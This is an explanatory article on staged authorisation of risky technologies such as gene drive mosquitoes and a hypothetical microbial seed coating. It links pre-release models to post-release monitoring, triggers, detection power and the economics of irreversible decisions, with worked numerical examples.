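# Staged authorisation of risky technologies: linking pre-release models to post-release monitoring

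## What staged authorisation is and where the proposal came from

Staged authorisation is a way of regulating technologies whose risks nobody can fully measure before people use them. The regulator grants permission in steps, each allowing a larger or less confined release than the last. Each step needs its own decision, based partly on what happened in the step before. Versions of the idea exist in the regulation of crops, pesticides, medicines, vehicles and AI systems, though seldom under this name.

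Staged authorisation is meant to deal with effects that appear only at a scale, or after a length of time, that no test can reproduce. A toxicologist can find out in a week whether a chemical kills fish in a tank, but finding out what ten years of its use will do to a river system takes ten years of use. Regulators cannot get that evidence before approval, so any approval has to rely on a prediction.

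The proposal to link staged authorisation to models and monitoring took its present form in a debate about gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it makes its carriers somewhat less fit. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either by reducing the number of mosquitoes that transmit it or by making those mosquitoes worse at transmitting it.

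Devos, Bonsall and colleagues (2021), in *Gene Drive-Modified Organisms*, point out that some gene drive-modified organisms would spread so widely and persist so long that nobody can test them by observation at the relevant scale. For example, Abram, Bouyer and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes*, note that if a gene drive makes one species of malaria mosquito scarce, another species may take over its breeding sites and may transmit disease more effectively. Cage trials cannot show whether this would happen, because a cage holds too little of the surrounding ecosystem. Researchers can use mathematical models to extrapolate from cage results to the field, but Devos, Mumford and colleagues (2022), in *Potential use of gene drive modified insects against disease vectors, agricultural pests*, acknowledge that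 extrapolating beyond the range of the data brings considerable uncertainty.

### The parts of a staged authorisation

Suppose a company has bred a soil bacterium that protects bean seedlings from root rot, and wants to sell bean seed coated with it. In the laboratory, heavy doses of the bacterium slow earthworm growth. Nobody knows whether the small amount on a seed will affect earthworms in a field, or whether the bacterium will build up in the soil over several seasons.

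The regulator might first allow sowing on 20 farms in one district for two years, then on 400 farms in three districts, and finally allow general sale. The permission can also be divided into modules, which the regulator can grant, extend or withdraw separately. A module may be a place, a quantity, a use, a group of users or a version of the product. In this example, each district could be a module, and so could use on peas. If the bacterium turned up in the streams of a hilly district, the regulator could end sowing there and let it continue in the other districts.

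A pre-release model is any explicit prediction, made before release, of how the technology will behave in use. A population simulation can serve as one, and so can a surrogate measure in a drug trial or a test of what an AI system can do. The seed company's model predicts that earthworm numbers on treated fields will settle at most 10 per cent below those on untreated ones. Post-release monitoring is the planned observation that tests this prediction and also looks for effects that nobody predicted. To judge change, it needs a baseline of measurements taken before the release or in places without the technology. A dry spring kills earthworms on all farms, so without counts from untreated farms the company could not separate the effect of the drought from that of the bacterium. For mosquitoes, Abram and colleagues want baselines from both release sites and comparison sites, over a period long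 enough to cover normal variation between seasons and years.

A trigger is a result, fixed in advance, that obliges the operator or the regulator to pause, investigate, restrict or withdraw. For the bean seed it might be a 25 per cent fall in earthworms relative to untreated fields. It is fixed early because once the company has sold seed and farmers have planned around it, everyone has an interest in disputing the number. A trigger's usefulness is limited by the detection power of the monitoring, which is the probability that monitoring reveals a harm of a given size if the harm is real. If counts on 20 farms have a power of 60 per cent for a 25 per cent fall, they will miss a real fall of that size four times in ten, and the regulator will see no sign of harm.

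At a decision point, the regulator brings the evidence together, judges the results of one stage, and allows, changes or refuses the next. How much a refusal helps depends on recallability, which is how far people can stop a release and undo its effects after they find a problem. The company can take unsold seed back from warehouses in a week, but it cannot remove the bacterium from the soil. That hardly matters if the bacterium dies out over the winter. But if it blows to neighbouring farms with the dust, releasing it on the first 20 farms may already have amounted to a full release.

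### Risk assessment and risk management

Regulators usually divide this work into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment estimates how likely the coating is to reduce earthworm numbers, and by how much. Risk management decides how much harm to accept and how to limit it. Earthworm counts can't determine whether having fewer rotten beans justifies losing a tenth of the earthworms, so officials or ministers who are accountable for the choice make that decision.

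According to Devos and colleagues, assessors first turn broad legal aims into specific things to protect. They then identify plausible ways the product could harm those things, state these pathways as hypotheses, and test them. Assessors also have to distinguish hazard from risk, as Bonsall urges in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Michael Bonsall*. A hazard is something that can do harm, while risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. The laboratory result about earthworms establishes a hazard, but it doesn't show how great the risk is at the dose a farmer sows.

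The European Union assigns risk assessment and risk management to separate institutions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses genetically modified organisms, while the European Commission and the member states decide on them. In *Assessment of genetically modified maize* (2026), EFSA's expert panel assessed the science behind the applicant's monitoring plan but left others to decide whether to adopt it, because monitoring counts as risk management. The separation helps shield scientists from pressure to reach a convenient answer. It also means the people who make a prediction do not control the observations that could prove it wrong.

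### Two kinds of monitoring

EU law on genetically modified organisms gives monitoring two aims. The first is to check the assumptions in the risk assessment. Case-specific monitoring does this by testing for a particular harm named in the assessment, with a hypothesis, a measure and normally an end date. The earthworm counts are an example. The second aim is to find harms that the assessors did not anticipate, which requires the broader observation called general surveillance. For the bean seed, this might consist of a telephone line for farmers and a yearly review of the bird and fish counts that other bodies already carry out. If anglers report dead trout below a treated valley, somebody still has to find out whether the deaths are unusual and whether the bacterium caused them.

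Under this division, an assessment that overlooks a harm also removes the monitoring best able to find it. EFSA's panel, in *New developments in biotechnology applied to animals* (2025), held that case-specific monitoring is necessary only where the assessment has found a risk or a critical uncertainty. In the maize case, the panel identified no potential environmental harm and so required no case-specific monitoring. That left only reports from importing and processing firms and searches of the scientific literature.

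General surveillance has to cover that gap, although it is the weaker method. According to Abram and colleagues, EFSA concluded in an earlier review that it would probably not work for gene drive insects, because observers would struggle to detect an ecological change, decide whether it was harmful and establish its cause over such distances and periods. When Brazil approved modified mosquitoes without a gene drive for commercial release, it required case-specific monitoring for a limited time and no general surveillance. Senegal chose an approach between the two for a programme that used sterile insects against tsetse flies. The environment ministry asked for monitoring although nobody had identified a pathway to harm, and the parties agreed to monitor fruit-feeding beetles and butterflies as indicators of ecosystem health.

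### The five recommendations of 2021

Devos, Mumford and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management recommendations for environmental releases of gene drive modified insects*, brought modelling, monitoring and phased permission together in one set of proposals. The authors were Yann Devos of EFSA, John Mumford, Michael Bonsall, Debora Glandorf and Hector Quemada. The first four had also contributed to an EFSA opinion on gene drive insects in 2020, and Mumford has disclosed funding from the Gates Foundation, among others, for work on the risks of such insects. They recommended that regulators and their advisers:

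1. write additional and more practical guidance for risk assessment;
2. turn policy goals and decision criteria into terms that assessors can use, so that everyone knows what counts as harm;
3. connect risk assessment and risk management more closely, by linking models made before release to monitoring after it;
4. weigh risks against benefits, and compare both with those of the alternatives;
5. authorise releases in modules and phases, so as to take on risk and uncertainty a little at a time.

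The first has partly happened. Abram and colleagues report that countries in the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on the safe handling of modified organisms, have welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives. The second matters because not every change is harmful. Some gene drives are meant to make a mosquito species scarce, and when one species declines, another will form a larger share of the catch even if its numbers have not risen. On the fourth, the most likely alternative to gene drive mosquitoes is the continued use of pyrethroids, insecticides that also poison many other insects.

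The third recommendation, for "closely interlinked pre-release modelling and post-release monitoring", concerns the split between assessors and managers. Usually, assessors predict, managers decide, and monitoring follows as a condition of the permit. This sequence does not guarantee that monitoring results reach the people who built the model, and EFSA's panel acknowledged in 2025 that feedback from monitoring into risk assessment needs improvement.

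A closer link between models and monitoring would work in both directions. Before release, the monitoring team would use the model to choose what to measure, where and for how long. In models of gene drive mosquitoes, for example, the drive takes several months to a few years to reach its greatest extent. Abram and colleagues therefore propose starting frequent ecological sampling around that time, when the drive has spread enough that it could have affected other species. After release, modellers would compare the observations with the prediction, correct the assumptions that proved wrong and give the assessors a revised forecast for the next, larger release.

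The fifth recommendation gives that comparison legal consequences by calling for a "modular, phased approach to authorisations". Phased testing was already familiar. In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies had described a testing pathway with milestones and decision points, adapted from World Health Organization guidance. The newer recommendation makes the steps part of the authorisation itself and allows regulators to grant it in parts. The scheme for the bean seed, with phases as steps in time, modules as separable parts and triggers fixed beforehand, is one interpretation of the recommendation, not a definition taken from the paper. A regulator could also divide the authorisation according to the technology's design. In their 2022 review, Devos and colleagues suggest that developers consider field testing a related strain that dies out on its own before releasing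 one that persists.

The five recommendations were an explicit alternative to a moratorium. Non-governmental organisations, parliamentarians and some scientists had called for one, or for strict application of the precautionary principle. Both sides agree that assessment before release leaves gaps. In an EFSA consultation that Devos and colleagues describe, several participants concluded from these gaps that reliable assessment was impossible and that releases should not go ahead. Advocates of staging conclude that a small release can supply some of the missing evidence, but this holds only if the release stays small.

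That condition is hard to meet for gene drives. Third World Network, a campaign group, objects that nobody can recall or reverse a gene drive release that goes wrong. Devos and colleagues themselves list the lack of any current recall method among the difficulties of open trials with the drives that spread most easily. The case for the fifth recommendation is therefore stronger for products that people can withdraw than for the insects that prompted it.

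### Single approval, bans and renewal

Under a single approval, the regulator decides once, using evidence from before release. Much pest control is approved this way. Regulators approve broad-spectrum insecticides on the basis of toxicity tests, and Abram and colleagues find that most jurisdictions do not require or enforce monitoring even for imported natural enemies of pests, which are meant to spread and persist. Ogoyi, Njagi and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* that follow-up of biological control dealt largely with whether the method worked. A regulator can withdraw a single approval, but the product stays on sale everywhere until it does. Under staged authorisation, the product stays at its current stage if the regulator does nothing.

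A ban avoids a product's harms but gives up its benefits and prevents the observations that could show whether the fears were justified. A moratorium is a ban with an end date or a condition for ending it. If that condition is good evidence about effects at full scale, nobody can meet it while the moratorium lasts. The harm done by waiting depends on the product. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, so delaying a product that reduces it could mean many more deaths, while bean growers with other remedies for root rot could wait for years with little harm.

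With periodic renewal, the regulator permits full use for a fixed term and reviews the evidence before extending it. Staging also requires a fresh decision, but the product reaches fewer people, farms or ecosystems before the first review. Under a ten-year licence, the bacterium could be in the soil of every bean farm in the country before anyone formally compared the earthworm counts with the prediction, whereas under the staged scheme it would be on 20 farms, provided it did not spread. Conditional approval, best known from medicines, lets a developer market a product on incomplete evidence but obliges it to supply the rest later. This too can expose everyone at once, and its advantage over an ordinary single approval depends on whether the regulator enforces the obligation.

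## The argument for releasing in stages, and its conditions

The argument for staging has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how much harm the technology would do in full use, and tests before release cannot settle the question.
2. A small release gives information about what a large one would do.
3. The small release can do only limited harm.
4. The regulator can still change the decision about the rest when the information arrives.

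If all four conditions hold, the regulator can learn about a large risk by taking a small one. A small release can still fail them. The bacterium on the bean seed, for example, might blow beyond the first 20 farms. If nobody counts the earthworms, the regulator learns nothing from the release, and if ministers have already promised general sale, the counts cannot affect the decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how companies adopt AI, reaches a similar result for business pilots. A pilot pays only if its benefit to the company exceeds its cost plus the income lost by not deploying fully at once.

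### Where the argument comes from

Economists worked out part of the argument in the 1970s, while studying irreversible decisions. Conventional cost-benefit analysis picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed separately that this method goes wrong when the decision could wait and better information is coming. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

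Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from keeping such a choice open. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates it with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it holds valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Waiting one period and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. A government that waits can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, this is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing to preserve the forest in both cases. The gain depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning, so there is no gain if waiting will not reduce the uncertainty.

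Staging goes beyond this theory in two ways. First, the government in the forest example learns by waiting, whereas some of the information about bean seed comes only from sowing it. Second, the original proofs dealt with all-or-nothing choices, or with benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. A regulator who can release 5 per cent or 20 per cent has a graded choice, where irreversibility does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues in response that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, except for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

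Drawing on the history of technology, Collingridge (1980) described a dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. Early on, society could still change a technology but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge did not expect better prediction to solve this. His proposed remedies include keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Many small units also leave more room for correction than a few very large ones. Staging follows the same approach by keeping a technology small enough to control easily until people know more about it.

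Regulation has since worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually caught up when a new technology did harm in a familiar way. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. This approach works only if the environment doesn't collapse in the meantime. Control was slower and more contentious when a product did harm in a previously unknown way, as with the chemicals that destroyed stratospheric ozone, so staging has most to offer in such cases.

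Collingridge explained why a regulator might hold a technology back, while the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, gave reasons for letting it go forward. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but he usually preferred resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering from them in better shape. He argued that forbidding every trial that might go wrong avoids small dangers but keeps people from learning how to deal with large ones.

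McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for institutions that learn in this way. They surveyed US health, safety and environmental programmes, and used the term planned adaptation for those that both revise their rules when knowledge improves and work to produce that knowledge. They found five, in fields including air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, builds on their work. It reserves the term planned adaptive regulation for policies with commitments, made at the outset, to re-examine the policy periodically and to gather the information needed to do so. One example is the US limits on major air pollutants, which the Environmental Protection Agency must revisit periodically. Most such schemes revise the rules for something already in wide use, whereas staging also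 caps exposure until the revision takes place.

### A worked example

An example in arbitrary units shows how much each premise matters. Suppose a technology has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless, in which case full release brings a benefit of 100, and a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case full release does damage of 1,000. Immediate full release then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

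Now suppose that the regulator releases 5 per cent first and decides about the rest later. If the technology is harmless, the first stage brings a benefit of 5. Delay costs a tenth of the remaining 95, which leaves 85.5 and makes a total of 90.5. If the technology is harmful, the first stage does damage of 50. Monitoring has a detection power of 80 per cent, so four times in five the regulator finds the harm and stops. Otherwise the regulator sees nothing wrong and releases the rest, and the damage reaches 1,000. The value of staging is

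0.95 × 90.5 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000) ≈ 74.

Delay takes 9 units off the expected benefit, while the chance to stop takes 38 off the expected harm. The result changes sharply when a premise fails:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Immediate full release | 45 |
| Staging, 80 per cent detection power | 74 |
| Staging, but nobody can contain harm from the first stage | 36 |
| Staging, but monitoring detects nothing | 36 |
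| Staging, 19 per cent detection power | 45 |
| Staging, 80 per cent power, one harmless technology in ten stopped by mistake | 66 |

If the harm spreads beyond the first stage, or the monitoring cannot detect it, staging delays the release without preventing any of the damage. It is then worse than releasing everything at once. The value of staging is 36 + 47.5*d*, where *d* is the detection power as a fraction, so it exceeds the value of immediate release once detection power is above about 19 per cent. This threshold is low, but a short survey of a rare harm can easily fall below it, so detection power should be calculated when the monitoring is designed.

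The basic formula leaves out false alarms, in which a harmless technology looks harmful and the regulator stops it. Each false alarm loses the 85.5 units of value still to come. If this happens to one harmless technology in ten, the value of staging drops to 66 units and the break-even detection power rises from 19 to 36 per cent. False alarms also limit how sensitive a trigger should be. Raising detection power from 80 to 90 per cent adds less than 5 units, and a rise of six percentage points in the false alarm rate would cancel that gain. A false alarm loses less value if the regulator only pauses the release and checks the result.

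Containment is also a matter of degree. With detection power of 80 per cent, staged release does better than immediate release until the first stage alone causes about 77 per cent of the full damage. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For a staged release, the useful measure is the share of total harm that has become unavoidable by the time the regulator can act.

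### The cost of delay

Critics of staging point out that people suffer while regulators learn. If a product would prevent a tenth of the world's malaria deaths, a one-year delay means that about 61,000 more people die, and these deaths are as irreversible as any ecological damage.

In the worked example, staging beats immediate release until delay destroys about 42 per cent of the remaining benefit. The margin is this wide because the possible harm is so large. If the damage were 200 instead of 1,000, immediate release would be worth 85 and staging slightly less than 84, so the regulator should approve the product outright. Staging is therefore worth the delay only for technologies whose worst outcome is many times larger than their benefit.

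Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can switch to the technology, but if it proves harmful, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. The best policy in the model is to let sectors adopt gradually, slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

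Acemoglu and Lensman found that if the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption. Its capacity to do harm grows along with its usefulness, and a short delay loses only a small share of the long-term benefits. This reasoning works better for income than for lives, because someone who dies during the delay gains nothing from later growth. A staged scheme can meet part of this objection by giving access first to those with the most to gain and by holding back only the most dangerous uses. If regulators cannot tailor taxes to each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk is low enough, which amounts to authorising it sector by sector.

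### Effects that appear only at scale

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption and reaches a conclusion that is awkward for staging. In his model, which has two periods, the probability of seeing a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If society can undo the adoption, it should adopt fully or not at all. Full adoption reveals the harm for certain, and the damage lasts only one period. It is worth

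*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* the damage, *μ* the probability that the technology is harmful and *δ* the weight given to the second period. Society should go ahead if the sum is positive. A small first step would bring less benefit and less knowledge.

Gans finds that a partial first step is best only when adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm lies in a middle range. The premise that the decision can be changed therefore requires the regulator to be able to hold back the rest of the release, but not to undo the first stage. If people could easily undo everything, including the harm, they would have little reason to start small.

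Under Gans's assumption, a 5 per cent release in the worked example would have a detection power of 5 per cent, and staging would be worth 38, less than immediate release. The first stage would have to cover 19 per cent to break even, and the best size would be about 60 per cent, too large for most people to call it a trial. Detection does not usually track scale so closely, because a careful survey of 20 farms can reveal more than careless use on 2,000. But some harms would not show up in any survey of a small release. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives the hypothetical example of a modern regulator deciding whether to allow the first steam engine, and suggests periodic reviews or small pilots instead of a yes-or-no decision. Pilots would have revealed exploding boilers and sooty air but not global warming, because a few engines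 do not measurably warm the planet.

Other effects depend on how people respond to one another. Gans cites a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but has broader effects on behaviour once deployed. Regulators can catch some of these effects by concentrating the first stage in one place. Sowing the treated seed on every bean field in one valley exposes that valley's streams to the full dose, whereas spreading the same quantity over 20 scattered farms exposes no stream to the full dose. Concentrating the release helps with local effects but not with global ones, for which the regulator has to rely on the pre-release model.

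A stage needs a minimum length as well as a maximum size, because some side effects become visible only after years, however large the release. If the bacterium takes four seasons to build up in the soil, a two-year stage on 400 farms will miss the build-up, while a five-year stage on 20 farms might detect it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which requires a larger release, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. Their model supports an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence arrives. No other scheme they consider has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows.

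### Users and investors who resist withdrawal

Each stage gives some people a reason to want the next one. Farmers buy drills that fit the coated seed, and the company builds a factory. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public. By the time the earthworm counts come in, the people who would lose from a refusal have organised, while those who would gain may not know they are affected.

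This resistance works like a loss of detection power, because a harm continues if the regulator finds it but does not act. If the regulator in the worked example stopped the release in only half of the cases where it detected harm, the value of staging would fall from 74 to 55. If it acted in fewer than about one in four, immediate release would be better. Such inaction is a realistic possibility, because regulators have often failed to withdraw medicines after confirmatory trials gave disappointing results.

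Defenders of staging reply that entrenchment is worse under a single approval, which creates all the users and investors before any evidence arrives. A staged permission can also be set to lapse unless the regulator renews it. Granger Morgan, speaking at a conference reported by IRGC, recommended such sunset dates to force reconsideration. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that as a technology grows, a regulator may lose the incentive to carry out a policy it announced earlier. They prove that, among schemes with their worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem, because the regulator always has reason to keep to it. However, they assume a regulator that pursues only society's interests and faces no pressure from elections or lobbyists.

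Inertia can also hold back a harmless technology. Morgan described a rule requiring extra metal in cast parts, adopted when engineers did not fully understand casting. They understand it well now, but the rule remains. Similarly, a staged permission with no date for the next decision could leave a useful product confined to 20 farms for decades.

### Acceptable steps to an unacceptable end

Staging also changes which technologies people consider acceptable. With the figures above, a regulator who can only approve or refuse should refuse any technology with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being harmful. With staging and 80 per cent detection power, the limit rises to about 27 per cent. Supporters see this as the purpose of staging, since it lets society try promising technologies that it would otherwise have to forbid.

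Opponents fear that a series of small steps will lead to an outcome nobody would have agreed to at the start. Each application is for only a little more than the last, and nobody has to defend the overall result. At the same conference, David Reiner explained that opponents of fracking in Europe had rejected even exploration wells for this reason. They feared the "camel's nose", which enters the tent first and is soon followed by the rest of the camel. The OECD's report on precaution advises regulators to concentrate on how and under what conditions to deploy a technology, and not simply on whether to allow it, but whether to allow it is the question these opponents most want answered.

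Their worry has a basis in the arithmetic. Suppose the possible damage is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Staging is then worth −34, so refusing the technology, which is worth 0, is better. If a regulator runs the first stage anyway and finds no harm, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The expected damage from releasing the rest would still be 99, which exceeds the expected benefit of 85. A consistent regulator would therefore refuse the second stage whatever the first one showed, so the first stage would have exposed people to danger without affecting the decision. In practice, though, a regulator that found no harm in the first stage would probably permit the second.

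The remedy is to assess the full release before authorising the first stage. An applicant for the first stage would have to describe the full release, and the regulator would have to say what evidence would make it acceptable. The National Academies illustrated how this could work with a hypothetical profile for a gene drive organism, which sets minimum standards before the research starts. These include a reduction of more than 60 per cent in the target population and less than 1 per cent interbreeding with related species over ten generations. If no realistic first-stage result could meet the standard, or if none could lead the regulator to refuse the full release, the regulator has no reason to authorise the first stage.

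### The case for refusing the first stage

Precaution can justify refusing a technology, not just releasing it in careful stages. The worked example assumes that the regulator knows the harm to be 1,000 and its probability to be 5 per cent, but the reason for staging was that the regulator did not know such figures. If the harm might be ten times larger, the regulator should refuse release instead of allowing it, and no small trial will establish how bad the worst case is. A trial that finds no harm provides evidence about common and early effects, but the case against the technology may rest on a rare or late one.

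Option value also applies to the decision to allow the first stage. A regulator who refuses permission this year can grant it next year, but one who allows the release of an organism that spreads by itself may never be able to take it back. Calling such a release a stage obscures the fact that it may be permanent. The dispute over island trials of gene drives centres on this problem. Refusal is especially attractive if regulators can get evidence in other ways, such as from contained experiments or a related strain that dies out.

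In most of the cases that the European Environment Agency studied, harm was more widespread by the time strong evidence arrived than when people first identified it. Sometimes it had occurred at exposures much lower than those first thought dangerous. The OECD reports the agency's conclusion that authorities should act on early warnings with weaker proof than scientists normally demand. A staged scheme whose triggers require statistical certainty does the opposite, because it lets the release grow until the proof is complete. Staged release also raises a question of fairness, because the people around the first site bear the risk while the knowledge and most of the later profits go to others.

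Critics of precaution, including Sunstein, answer that it can paralyse decisions, because refusing a product can also harm people. This argument is strong when the existing harm is large and certain, as with malaria, and much weaker when people could get the product's benefits in another way. Together, the arguments favour refusal when nobody can confine the first stage, the worst possible harm far exceeds the benefit, and people can manage without the product. They do not favour refusing a coated bean seed whose bacterium dies over the winter. If only a release can supply the missing evidence, a refusal has to be justified by the size of the possible harm.

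## How a prediction before release is tested by monitoring afterwards

The loop linking a model to monitoring starts with naming a possible harm and ends with deciding on the next stage. A mistake at any step can leave the regulator reassured by results that contain almost no information.

### Naming the harm and the path to it

*Identifying and detecting potentially adverse ecological outcomes* (Hayes, Hosack and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of looking for possible harms from gene drives, one of which is a checklist of what has gone wrong with similar products. The checklist is quick, but it covers only hazards people already know about. For example, before the British field trials of herbicide-tolerant crops, almost every commentator overlooked changes in farming practice as a possible hazard. In the trials, those changes had both good and bad effects on wildlife.

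The other way is structured hazard analysis, which ecologists have borrowed largely from industrial and aerospace engineering. In a fault tree, for example, analysts start from the harm and work backwards through everything that would have to happen first. For the coated bean seed, suppose the bacterium has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving in the soil, then a 1 in 10 chance of multiplying to a harmful density, and then a 1 in 5 chance of reaching the depth where earthworms feed. All three steps must happen for the harm to occur, so the whole path has a probability of 1 in 100. If an experiment shows that one of these steps almost never happens, the company may not need to test the others.

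Hayes and colleagues recommend doing this analysis as soon as researchers have shown that a genetic construct works, so that it can shape the cage experiments that follow. They acknowledge that it needs a detailed description of the ecosystem, that the experts are usually volunteers with little time, and that the experts may still miss some paths. The 1 in 100 figure applies only to the path that the experts identified.

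### The prediction, the baseline and the trigger

The prediction has to be numerical so that monitoring can test it. Earthworm counts can contradict the company's forecast of a fall of at most 10 per cent, but no observation could contradict a statement that the coating is "unlikely to harm earthworms". Numerical forecasts often need correcting, because organisms behave differently outside the laboratory. Hayes and colleagues cite genetically modified salmon that grew much larger than wild salmon when raised in a hatchery but only slightly larger in stream-like conditions.

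Whether the counts can test the forecast depends on how much earthworm numbers vary anyway. Suppose they vary between farms with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the average. A comparison of 20 treated farms with 20 untreated ones then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

0.4 × √(2/20) ≈ 13 percentage points.

The team declares a fall only if it observes one of at least 21 per cent, because a harmless coating would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The team has about a 63 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of 25 per cent, but only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of 10 per cent. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take about 32 farms in each group for a 25 per cent fall and almost 200 in each group for a 10 per cent fall.

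A baseline count of earthworms on all 40 farms before sowing is a cheaper way to gain power, because it lets the team allow for farms that always have more of them. With a correlation of 0.7 between the earlier and later counts, the standard error drops to about 9 points and the power to detect a 25 per cent fall rises to 87 per cent. Nobody can collect these baseline counts after the release. Abram and colleagues advise teams to test their counting methods before the baseline begins, because changing the method later can make counts from before and after the release impossible to compare. They also warn that untreated sites close to a gene drive release may stop being useful comparisons once the modified mosquitoes reach them.

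Abram and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree before the trial on the acceptable range for each measure, and on how certain they must be that a result lies outside it. The trigger for a pause has to be set below the level of harm it is meant to detect. If the company must pause at an observed fall of 25 per cent, a real fall of 25 per cent will trigger a pause only half the time, because chance makes the observed fall too small as often as too large. Detecting a real fall of that size four times in five requires a trigger of about 17 per cent. A harmless coating would then cause a pause about 3 per cent of the time. If the real fall were 10 per cent, at the edge of the forecast, the company would have to pause about one time in five even though its prediction was right.

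### When monitoring finds no harm

Rare harms need a different calculation, because the usual result is that nobody sees any. Suppose the coating might cause severe allergic reactions in people who handle the seed. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that none of *n* people reacts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

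*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" as a reminder to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30 cases. By this rule, ruling out a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without that harm.

| People exposed, none harmed | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
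|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 10 per cent |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 63 per cent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95 per cent |

If 1 in 10,000 people who handle the seed have a severe reaction, a stage of 1,000 people would produce no severe reactions nine times in ten. If a million people then handled the seed, about 100 would have a severe reaction.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every case. If doctors report only half of the reactions, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises researchers to ask, when a study reports no harm, how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. The observations must also be independent, and in ecology it can be hard to decide what counts as one observation. Hayes and colleagues point out that in a breeding experiment with gene drive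 animals, it could be each fertilised egg, each mating or each modified animal. 30,000 bean seeds in one field share the same soil and weather, so they are closer to one observation than to 30,000 independent ones.

The rule of three is of little use if the harm also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a planned safety study of 1,250 patients given the inhaled painkiller methoxyflurane. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who did not receive it.

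Developers can learn about a rare harm sooner by measuring an earlier, more common step on the path to it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that developers of driverless cars track near misses and correct their causes, instead of waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate. This works only if the near misses come from the same faults as the crashes.

### Looking at the data more than once

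Monitoring data arrive month by month, and it would be wrong to ignore signs of harm until a stage is over. But each extra look at the data raises the probability of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports that if the false alarm rate is 5 per cent at each look, the overall rate rises to 14 per cent with five looks, 19 per cent with ten and 37 per cent with a hundred. Five separate experiments would give 23 per cent. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

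Pocock proposed a stricter standard at each look. With five planned looks, investigators should stop only if a result would arise by chance less than 1.58 per cent of the time. In a lymphoma trial Pocock used as an example, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one treatment and 23 of 67 to the other by the fifth look. This difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5 per cent level, but it was inconclusive under the stricter standard. The method works only if investigators fix the number of looks in advance. Of 38 cancer trials whose organisers answered Pocock's question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

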